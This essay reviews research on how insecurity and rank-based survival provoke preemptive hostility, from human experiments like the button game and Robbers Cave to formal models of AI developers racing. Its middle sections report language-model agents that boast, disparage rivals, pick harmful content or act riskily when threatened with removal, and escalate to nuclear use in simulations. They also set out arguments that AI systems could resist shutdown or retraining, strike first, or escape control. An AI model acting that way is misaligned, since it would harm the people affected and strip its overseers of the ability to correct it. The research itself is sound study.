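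In 2012, the journalist Kurt Eichenwald reported in *Microsoft's Lost Decade* that Microsoft engineers withheld information from colleagues to keep them from getting ahead in the company's forced rankings, which it dropped in 2013. His sources chose to talk to a reporter, so they may not have been typical. A field study by Pull and Glökler (2020) also suggests that forced ranking may make employees less cooperative.

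*Cut to the Curve* describes a multinational company where a strict limit on top ratings pushed some employees down a level. These employees were at least 34 per cent more likely to quit, even though the company reassured them about their careers and paid them larger bonuses than their top-ranked colleagues. Rank evidently mattered to them for more than the money that came with it.

### Attacks that gain nothing except safety

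A worker who sabotages a rival may simply want the bonus. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a game with no prize for attacking. Two strangers each start with 1,500 yen and a button. If neither presses it within a minute, both keep their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, destroys 1,000 yen of the other's money and disables the other's button. The attacker therefore ends up with 1,400 yen and the victim with 500.

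Someone who cares only about money would press the button only to avoid being the victim. A spiteful person might press it even without that fear, to end up 900 yen ahead of the other player. To separate these motives, the experimenters gave some participants a partner who could not attack. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports that only 1 of 26 people attacked a harmless partner, while almost half attacked when both players could. Nearly everyone who pressed the button did so within the first second.

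People sometimes attack when they gain nothing but safety. The experiment is evidence that the threat of being attacked causes this, because its two versions differed mainly in whether the partner could attack. But people facing a harmless partner also couldn't claim self-defence, so some spiteful people may have held back to avoid looking bad. With only 26 people, the true rate of attacks on harmless partners could be as high as about 20 per cent.

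The attackers' fear was reasonable, given how others behaved. If q is the chance that the partner attacks, and two attackers are equally likely to be first, waiting is worth an average of 1,500 − 1,000q. Attacking is worth 1,400 against a partner who waits and an average of 950 against one who attacks, or 1,400 − 450q overall. Attacking is therefore better when q is above 18 per cent. Almost half of the participants attacked, so attacking was the better choice in this group. If only spiteful people had attacked, about 1 in 26, everyone else would have done better to wait. Most of the danger came from people who were afraid of each other, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

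Later experiments changed the amounts. The thresholds in this table come from the same calculation:

| | Yen if nobody attacks | Yen for the attacker | Yen for the victim | Attacking pays if q is above | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | almost half |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 33% | 19% |
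| Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, one against one | 500 | 400 | 100 | 40% | about 40% |

In the 2017 experiment, 34 of 176 students (19 per cent) attacked. At that rate, waiting was worth about 904 yen on average and attacking about 861, so attacking was on average a mistake. The 2016 experiment had the highest threshold, yet twice as many people attacked as in 2017. One possible reason is that victims in 2016 lost 80 per cent of their money instead of half, and people may fear a near-total loss more than the average payoffs justify. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, participants in 2016 had five minutes to think before the game began.

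Hostility between groups had little to do with these attacks. In 2017 the experimenters divided students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the attack rate was 19.3 per cent whether the partner came from the student's own group or the other one. Thirty per cent of men attacked, compared with 5 per cent of women. Artificial groups like these have no history of conflict, so the result doesn't show how Serbs and Croats would have played.

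Mifune and colleagues found that groups of three facing one person attacked about twice as often as players in any other pairing. They had expected people to attack more often when facing a group of three, but people didn't. A group of three stood to lose 1,200 yen in all, while its lone opponent stood to lose 400. Mifune and colleagues also suggested that the groups may have expected a lone opponent to be frightened of them and therefore likely to attack, which would be a case of what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

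The button game lasts only one round. In the longer game that Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, studied, two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses everything earned so far, can earn much less from then on and cannot retaliate. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. They found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and considerably less hostility where players trusted each other. (Later sections cover experiments that simulate a race between AI developers, and others in which AI systems are the players.)

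### The Robbers Cave experiment

The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif wanted to know whether a contest could turn ordinary boys into enemies, and what would reconcile them. In the summer of 1954, he and his colleagues took 22 eleven-year-olds to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys came from white, Protestant, middle-class families and did not know each other. The researchers screened out boys with obvious problems at home or school, formed two groups of similar strength and kept them apart for about a week. Each group hiked, swam and cooked together, and developed its own leaders and customs. The groups named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles.

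The staff then announced a tournament, with events such as baseball, tug-of-war and tent pitching. The winners would get a trophy, medals and pocket knives, and the losers would get nothing. After losing at tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. The Rattlers raided the Eagles' cabin, and the Eagles, armed with sticks and bats, raided the Rattlers' cabin in return. When the Eagles won the tournament, the Rattlers stole their medals and knives. By then only about 7 per cent of the friends the boys chose were from the other group.

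Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not help, and the boys threw food at each other. So the staff created problems that neither group could solve alone. They blocked the camp's water supply, and both groups searched for the fault. The boys pooled their money to rent a film. When a truck that was due to fetch food apparently would not start, they pulled it together with the tug-of-war rope. No single task ended the hostility, but it faded over several days. At the end, 36 per cent of the Rattlers' friendship choices were Eagles, and 23 per cent of the Eagles' choices were Rattlers. The boys asked to go home on one bus, and on the way the Rattlers spent $5 of prize money on drinks for everyone.

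Sherif and his colleagues concluded in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (1961) that competition for prizes only one side could win had caused the hostility, and that shared goals had reduced it. Everyone gained from the work on the truck, as with the dyke. But the boys were not in danger when the tournament began, so the study is better evidence about zero-sum rewards than about fear.

The experimenters wrote the rules, adjusted the scoring to keep the tournament close and let much of the raiding go ahead. In *Social Psychology and Intergroup Relations* (1976), Michael Billig argued that the staff were a third group in the camp, and the most powerful one. The psychologist Gina Perry went through Sherif's archives and interviewed former campers for *The Lost Boys* (2018), and concluded that the staff had encouraged the conflict.

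Perry also described a similar camp that Sherif ran in New York State in 1953, where the boys made friends before the staff split them up. Staff secretly took clothes and damaged belongings so that each group would blame the other. The boys worked out that the adults were responsible and refused to become enemies, and Sherif abandoned the study.

Robbers Cave also had only two groups and no comparison camp without a tournament. Some rivalry appeared before anyone mentioned prizes, when the boys heard another group using the ball field and became possessive about it. Tyerman and Spencer (1983), in *A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave Experiments*, watched English scouts who already knew each other compete at their annual camp and saw no comparable hostility. This result and the failed camp of 1953 suggest that competing for prizes is less likely to make boys hostile to each other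 if they are already friends.

### Family history and zero-sum thinking

The anthropologist George Foster, who worked in rural Mexico, suggested in the 1960s that people in many societies see good things as limited in supply, so that one person's gain must be another's loss. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) looked for this belief by surveying about 20,400 US residents online between 2020 and 2023.

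Chinoy and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed that gains for one ethnic group, for non-citizens, for a trading partner or for one income class generally come at others' expense. People who saw one of these relationships as zero-sum tended to see the others that way too, so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, which averaged about 0.51. Higher scores went with more support for redistribution and affirmative action, and also for tighter limits on immigration. Democrats scored somewhat higher than Republicans on average, but scores varied widely within both parties.

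The index measures a belief about how the world works, which is different from k. A person can believe that immigrants gain at citizens' expense without minding, or resent a trading partner's share while knowing that trade benefits both countries. But the belief can affect an otherwise neutral actor in the same way as a high k, because it makes another's gain look like the actor's own loss.

Respondents also placed their own household and those of their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents on a five-step income scale. They scored about 0.02 lower for each step their family had risen from one generation to the next, a difference of roughly a tenth of the typical spread between people. Rises two or three generations back mattered about as much as recent ones. Immigrants averaged 0.47, compared with 0.52 for people with no immigrant parents or grandparents.

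Black respondents scored about 0.05 higher than white respondents with similar characteristics, and people who reported an enslaved ancestor scored about 0.08 higher than those who did not. Among Black respondents, the gap between those who reported an enslaved ancestor and those who did not was only 0.02. Chinoy and colleagues suggest this gap is small because slavery and the racism that followed affected all Black Americans, including those whose own ancestors were free. The comparison is also less reliable because 44 per cent of Black respondents did not know whether they had an enslaved ancestor. People whose grandparents grew up in counties with more slavery in 1860 also had higher scores, even after allowing for race and enslaved ancestors.

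These are all correlations, since nobody can randomly assign a family's history. People who see life as zero-sum may also remember their family's fortunes differently. Chinoy and colleagues checked this by using ancestors' occupations instead of remembered income, and upward mobility still went with less zero-sum thinking. But families that rise may differ in other ways, such as what parents teach their children. Downward mobility was not clearly linked to more zero-sum thinking, which doesn't fit well with the idea that losing ground causes it.

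Chinoy and colleagues also used the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries whether people can get rich only at others' expense. By comparing people born in the same country at different times, they could separate the effect of age from that of economic conditions. People whose country's economy grew faster during their first 20 years had less zero-sum views. Faulty family memories are less likely to explain this result, but periods of fast growth also differ from slow ones in schooling, politics and much else. The difference was also small. People who grew up with growth of 5 per cent a year scored only about 0.02 lower on the scale from 0 to 1 than people who grew up with none.

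## Do AI agents become adversarial when their survival depends on rank?

Researchers can also run contests for survival with AI agents in place of people, changing one rule at a time. The agents are large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting human text and that companies then train to be helpful and avoid harm. The researchers tell each model in its instructions that losers will disappear, although nothing actually happens to a model that loses, and check whether it behaves differently.

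### Debates in which the loser disappears

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discuss questions over several rounds. In one version they simply debated. In the other, their instructions called the discussion a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would "be removed from the platform". Another model rated their answers for boasting, alarmist language, insults and flattery. Higher scores mean more of this behaviour:

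| Task | Ordinary debate | Loser removed | Loser removed, with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a factual answer | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The scores rose more than fourfold on the two open-ended tasks, where no correct answer could settle the argument. Boasting accounted for most of the increase, followed by alarmist language and then insults. The essays' factual accuracy score also fell from 0.50 to 0.26.

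The fair judge was another model that commented on the quality of each answer after every round. It reduced hostility but did not always improve the agents' work. On the factual task, the share of correct answers fell from 20 to 10 per cent. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the guesses a hard search needs. A judge that favoured particular agents whatever they wrote mostly led to flattery. Hostility also fell when the agents reviewed each other, but as eliminations continued, more of them disparaged rivals in their reviews to save themselves.

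The hostile version introduced a single winner, a zero-sum game and removal together, so the experiment can't show whether the threat of removal had a larger effect than the incentive to win. The models may also have been imitating how contestants talk in stories about such games.

### Which part of the threat matters?

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, tested the parts separately. Their models chose internet memes to post on a simulated social network and earned points, called karma, for popular posts. Some of the memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or false claims about a public figure. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under survival pressure, by about 15 percentage points on average. Sakib and colleagues then gave three of the models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B) the same events with different instructions:

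| Change to the instructions | Change in harmful choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Pursue karma aggressively | −2.0 |
| Threatening language only | −3.0 |
| Double the karma target, with no elimination | −1.0 |
| Eliminate agents that miss the target, in calm language | +9.2 |

Only the elimination rule had a clear effect, but the effect could be small because the margin of error runs from 1 to 17 points.

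Harmful memes were also a poor way to survive. If a harmless meme earned 6 points, a harmful one with the same appeal had a 70 per cent chance of earning 6 and a 30 per cent chance of being removed by moderators, in which case the agent lost 4. The harmful meme therefore earned 3 points on average. When all ten models competed in a tournament, the three that posted the fewest harmful memes took the top three places.

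Survival in *MemeEconomy* depended on meeting a fixed target, so a rival's success did not endanger anyone. In the tournament, the agents could see each other's scores, yet those in the lower half chose harmful memes about as often as those in the upper half. It is also doubtful that the models were protecting themselves, because when they advised a client under the same pressure, they recommended harmful memes 9 points more often than they had chosen them for themselves. They may have been responding to what a desperate situation seemed to call for, whether it was their own or a client's.

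A threat of removal can produce misconduct even without a rival. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), an agent managed a company's financial records and faced dismissal if the company kept making losses. It worked properly in normal conditions but could turn to risky behaviour under the threat. Competition without a threat to survival may be milder. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of simulated agents' actions under moderate survival pressure, and disappeared when every agent survived and competed only to reproduce. However, attacking a potential mate would have hurt the attacker's own chances of reproducing, so the two versions differed in more than the threat to survival.

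Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, made survival depend directly on rank. Six agents in two teams gathered materials for building projects, and after every ten turns an overseer eliminated whichever agent had contributed least. Holding back a rival therefore protected an agent as well as working harder did, and agents could attack or steal. All of them ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, but Kumar and colleagues gave them different written rules:

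- With rules that told them to sabotage opponents and put their own survival first, 33.6 per cent of their actions were aggressive, and none of the agents survived.
- With rules to be helpful, harmless and honest, they were never aggressive.
- With rules that allowed attacks and theft only if survival demanded it, 0.6 per cent of their actions were aggressive.

The last result is the most useful here. The agents faced elimination by rank and were allowed to fight to survive, but they almost never fought. They may have judged fighting too risky, since an attack had only a 25 per cent chance of success. Kumar and colleagues ran no version without rules, so it is unclear what the agents would have done without them. Every version also included shared team projects, so the experiment can't show whether a common goal prevented fighting.

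Other simulations have given mixed results. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes one simulation in which survival incentives led to more cooperative social structures, and another in which competition between groups helped agents keep cooperating within their own groups.

### Concern for a rival's score without a threat

Some models give up points to outrank a peer even when no model's survival is at stake. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to choose how many points they and another model would receive. One option gave the model 5 points and its peer 7, and another gave it 4 points and its peer 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose the second, which gave them 1 point less and their peer 5 points less. If a model maximizes its own points minus k times its peer's, this choice implies that k is above 0.2.

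The choice doesn't reveal the motive, though. The rejected option was the only one of four that left the model behind its peer, so a model that disliked being behind but didn't value being ahead would have made the same choice. GPT-5-mini said the rejected option left it "worse off comparatively", while Mistral Small preferred the same option as Claude and called it fair. A Qwen model's response to an aggressive move by its peer was harder to explain as fairness, because it gave up 4 points to lower the peer's score. Grok 3 mini mostly tried to maximise its own points.

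### Training models to win

Competition can also change a model through its training, without any threat in its instructions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote competing versions of a message, 20 simulated readers picked their favorite, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. Another model then checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms.

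Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 per cent. In election messages, disinformation rose from 5.7 to as much as 7.2 per cent for Qwen and from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent for Llama. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent with one training method and to 6.6 per cent with the other.

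This is weak evidence about insecurity, because no rival threatened the models and they misled their audience instead of harming a competitor. The process is closer to natural selection, since training keeps whatever wins, regardless of whether the model has a motive to win. Selection doesn't fully explain the result either, because Qwen's sales pitches won less than 1 percentage point more often after training, yet the share that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9 per cent to 1.3 or 1.4 per cent, depending on the method.

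### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the games. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

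Deadlines seemed to greatly affect how GPT-5.2 played. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight that had a time limit. Its typical peak escalation rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline, on a scale where 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out war. Like a declining state, a model that is losing as the deadline approaches has nothing to gain from waiting. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

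Escalation also depended on which models were playing. In the same scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated until one was threatening a strategic nuclear strike, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. This suggests that the danger built into the scenario was not enough on its own to cause a spiral.

Payne also reports that in every game about a shifting balance of power, the models reasoned that they should act before their opportunity closed. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the models were told that the opportunity might not come again and were given roles, such as a declining power or an unpredictable leader. Payne thinks the models learned to reason this way from human writing, including Cold War texts that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

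Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, for one-off advice in a crisis and found far less nuclear use than Payne did. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Part of the difference arises because Payne's games gave the models many chances to use the weapons. An average game involved about 31 choices, so even a 2 per cent chance each time would lead to nuclear use in 47 per cent of games. The rest of the difference may come from facing an opponent who escalates, the roles or the choice of models.

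Jensen and colleagues also told models that their state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Three of the eight models then chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and the other five showed no clear change. The mention of a strike may have contributed more to the increase than the danger to the state.

Changing the name of the country had a larger effect. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy, but it suggests that a model's idea of how a country behaves can matter more than the danger the country is in. Language can matter too. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026),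 in which some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

### Failures of coordination and conflicts of interest

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the ways groups of AI agents can fail into miscoordination, where agents want the same outcome but fail to act together; conflict, where they want different outcomes; and collusion, where they cooperate at someone else's expense.

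Insecurity can lead to miscoordination or conflict. A failed stag hunt looks like miscoordination, which better communication could fix. If only the stronger agent is safe, the agents have a real conflict. Kumar's overseer created such a conflict by eliminating four of the six agents no matter how well they worked together. A different elimination rule could have saved all six, but better communication could not.

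### Could humans and AI systems fear each other?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024), the philosopher Simon Goldstein used the bargaining theory of war to argue that humans and AI systems could end up in the same position as insecure states. He considered AI systems with roughly human abilities and goals of their own. Each side would struggle to judge the other's strength and intentions, partly because AI systems' capabilities are hard to measure and their inner workings are hard to interpret. Those capabilities could also grow quickly, which creates a commitment problem. A weak system might promise to cooperate, but humans would have little reason to expect it to keep the promise once it was strong, so they might act against it early.

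In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib described the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Humans can switch off or retrain a system whose goals they dislike, so the system does better by resisting before they try. Humans who foresee this do better by acting first. This holds even if neither side hates the other. Salib and Goldstein proposed letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then benefit from a long series of small trades, which they would lose if they fought.

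One objection is that an AI agent might not be neutral to begin with. If its goals required resources that humans need, securing its survival would not end the conflict. Trade might still help, but only while the agent gained more from trading than from taking the resources.

It is also unclear who the other party to a bargain would be. It could be a single running copy, all the copies together, or the next version that the company trains. Human leaders can't bind their successors either, but they usually want roughly the same thing from one day to the next. When Jensen and colleagues asked models the same crisis question five times, however, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. Goldstein's argument is about future systems, which may be more consistent, but today's models have not shown preferences stable enough to treat them as parties to an agreement.

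Because humans train AI systems, they also have an influence over them that states don't have over their rivals. A system that did not mind being switched off would have no reason to strike first, and giving it property might create interests for it to defend. The case for bargaining is therefore strongest if developers can't reliably control their systems' goals.

Even then, a bargain may not last if the systems become much more powerful than people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could put itself at the top of a hierarchy of states. If the superintelligence escaped human control, it could take that place itself. It would have little to fear from humans and little reason to keep a promise it had made when it was weaker. Any legal rights humans had given it would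 not change that, because humans could no longer enforce its side of the bargain.

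## When do models predict that AI developers will race, and when that they will hold back?

Formal models of AI development generally predict that developers will race when the risk of disaster is small relative to what each gains by moving faster, and hold back when the risk is large. In several models, either outcome can last when the risk is in between, depending on what each developer expects its rivals to do. The models differ on how much a shared danger restrains developers, and on whether it is safer for them to know how much progress their rivals have made.

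### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first formal model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

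If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets a payoff of 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A neutral team can have an enmity near 1 without hating its rivals if it expects the winner to dominate everyone else.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader's safety is s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.3, which gives it an expected payoff of about the same amount. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader therefore stays ahead only if its safety is no higher than 0.3/e, and a smaller lead would force it to take more risk. At an enmity of 1, its safety can be at most 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.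 At an enmity of 0.5, its safety can be 0.6, which reduces the chance of disaster to 40 per cent.

Now suppose neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and µ is 1. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 1 percentage point. At an enmity of 1, winning is worth s more than losing, so the team gains 0.01s. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 1 percentage point more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal when s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

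The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell that it is weak and needs to take risks, or that a rival is close behind. Lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster in every case. So does a higher µ, which means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. More teams usually make disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because the winner among many teams is then probably skilled enough not to take risks.

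Each team in this model chooses its safety level once, so it can't slow down and see whether its rivals follow. Waiting also helps only through the team's own precautions, whereas in reality safety research may improve in the meantime. Later models changed both assumptions.

### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) compares racing (developing AI capabilities at full speed) with pacing (developing them at a speed that safety work can match). Two firms can each change speed at any time. A racing firm adds one unit of capability per unit of time, while safety advances at a slower speed, g. If g is 1/2, safety work can keep up with firms that develop at half speed.

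A disaster can happen at any moment, but only while the more advanced firm is beyond the level that safety has reached. The disaster would end both firms' profits permanently. The hazard, which is the rate at which this happens, depends only on the more advanced firm, so the less advanced firm adds no risk.

Until a disaster occurs, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at a rate of exp(αA − βB). With α = 2 and β = 1, adding 0.01 to the firm's own capability raises its profit by about 2 per cent, and adding 0.01 to its rival's lowers it by about 1 per cent. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The ratio β/α resembles the rivalry coefficient that Catalini and colleagues used.

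Each firm's profit grows at a rate of α − β if both race, but only g(α − β) if both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's growth rate, and both would rather pace if the hazard is higher than that. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoff is 0.5.

A firm that leads a rival who will race whatever happens has a different calculation to make. Slowing down costs it (1 − g)α of growth, because it gives up its own progress and still suffers from its rival's. It slows down only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 with the same numbers. Between the two cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but neither will pace alone:

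| Hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | Only racing |
| **From 0.5 to 1.0** | Racing or pacing |
| **Above 1.0** | Only pacing |

In many cases the hazard will rise as capability moves further ahead of safety. For these cases, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising hazard.

Their example has an effective hazard of 0.9, and both firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Payoffs are in units of the firm's starting flow of profit. If both firms race from level positions, each gets 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.3448. If both pace, each gets 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40. A firm that leads by 0.1 and has reached the limit of what is safe gets 0.3448 by racing. If it instead paces until its rival catches up, it gets 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing and about 0.370 if the rival then starts pacing.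 Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

Expectations affect whether developers race in the range from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where β is the harm from a rival's progress. The width of this range is (1 − g)β, or 0.5 in the example. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls to 0.25 while the upper one stays at 1.0, so the range widens to 0.75. If β were zero, the cutoffs would be the same and expectations wouldn't matter.

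More harm from a rival's progress therefore makes mutual pacing possible at lower hazards, because the firms have less to gain by racing together, but it gives neither firm a reason to slow down alone. Insecurity has a milder effect here than in the dyke game, where a high enough k made families stop cooperating whatever their neighbour did. The effect is milder partly because, in the profit formula, a rival's progress takes the same percentage of a firm's profit whether the firm races or paces, so racing offers no protection against it. If the winner could drive the loser out of business, a firm would have more reason to match its rival's speed.

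Faster safety work favours pacing. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so at a constant hazard of 0.9 only pacing can last. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard increases during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later.

Pacing also has to start early enough to be worthwhile. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, and two equally capable firms are already past the safe limit. They gain from pausing until safety catches up only if they are less than about 0.06 units past the limit, a gap that safety work would close in 0.12 units of time. If they are further past it, both do better by racing forever, even though they would have preferred pacing if they had started at the limit.

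### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far, the firms can see each other's progress. But AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so one may speed up for some time before a rival finds out. In a second version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay. Both firms pace as long as each sees the other pacing, and both race forever once either sees the other speed up.

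A firm that cheats can race unnoticed throughout the delay. By the time its rival responds, it has a lead of (1 − g) times the delay, and it keeps that lead. At a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.382 after a delay of 0.3 and 0.410 after a delay of 1. Pacing is worth 0.40, so it survives only if the delay is no longer than about 0.61. That is the time a racing firm needs to add 0.61 units of capability. The longest delay depends heavily on the hazard:

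| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | Pacing never survives |
| **0.7** | 0.20 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 |
| **1.0 or more** | Any delay |

Between the cutoffs, pacing is therefore easiest to sustain when the danger is greatest. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, firms hold back without the threat of retaliation, because racing isn't worthwhile even for a firm that is never caught. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting their internal research be followed by outside evaluators such as METR, which tests advanced AI models.

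This version assumes that an AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is released. If an unreleased model could escape its developer's control, the danger would begin earlier, while rivals still believed that everyone was holding back.

The result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes disaster more likely. In their model, teams choose only once, so a team can learn only how close its rivals are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use information to respond when a rival breaks an agreement. Information may therefore be dangerous when it shows that a rival has nearly caught up, but it is useful for confirming that the rival has kept its promise. In practice, the same measurement of an AI system's capabilities may reveal both.

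Faster information can do harm when firms doubt each other, but it can also prevent a race to disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop development but cannot restart it. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the technology passes a certain level, because one firm can stop at that level knowing that the other will see it and then prefer to stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

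They then suppose that a rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop, but the disaster is so likely that even this chance matters. Time is again measured by how long a firm takes to add one unit of capability:

- If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, both firms may stop together, though they may also race for ever.
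- If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- If it takes less than about 0.56, stopping first can be worthwhile because a reasonable rival will soon follow.

The middle case is the worst because news travels fast enough for each firm to keep racing while it waits for proof that the other has stopped, but too slowly for either to risk stopping first. A moderately fast inspection system could therefore do more harm than a slow one, at least when trust is this low.

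### When a shared disaster restrains nobody

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because a disaster would ruin them both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a disaster that hits every player cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting a rival do so, so the players race however large the disaster would be.

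A firm can choose to race despite the danger if it believes that its rival will go ahead anyway. Suppose the rival is about to release a system with a 20 per cent chance of ruining both firms. If the firm releases a similar system first, the chance of ruin is still 20 per cent, but the firm might win the market. Doubling the damage makes releasing and holding back worse by the same amount, so it doesn't change the firm's decision.

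In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. A firm exactly level with its rival cannot do so alone, because the rival will keep pushing the technology forward. It has a reason to slow down only if the rival might do the same. The risk of a shared disaster therefore restrains developers to the extent that each thinks its own choice affects the chance of disaster, either directly or by influencing others. The size of the danger gives little reason for restraint to a developer convinced that a rival will build the same thing next month.

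How long firms race also depends on whether stopping removes the danger. In the main version of *Racing to Ruin*, all the risk comes from developing new technology, so the risk ends when the firms stop, and a higher hazard makes them stop sooner. But if existing systems remain dangerous, a higher hazard can make the race longer. A firm then stops only when the proportional gain in profit from continuing is smaller than the growth in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard.

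Suppose continuing raises profit at a rate of 0.5, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is growing at 0.2 per unit of time. The firm stops if the hazard's growth, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard, exceeds 0.5. If the hazard is now 0.1, the result is 0.2/0.2 = 1, and the firm stops. If it is already 0.9, the result is 0.2/1.0 = 0.2, and the firm continues. A firm already in severe danger expects less future profit, so it loses less when the danger rises a little. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* avoids this problem because, in its model, safety work continues during a pause and eventually makes existing systems safe.

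All these models assume that developers know how great the danger is. With the numbers above, if one firm thinks the hazard is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 0.9, the first will race even if it trusts its rival completely, and better monitoring won't persuade it to pace.

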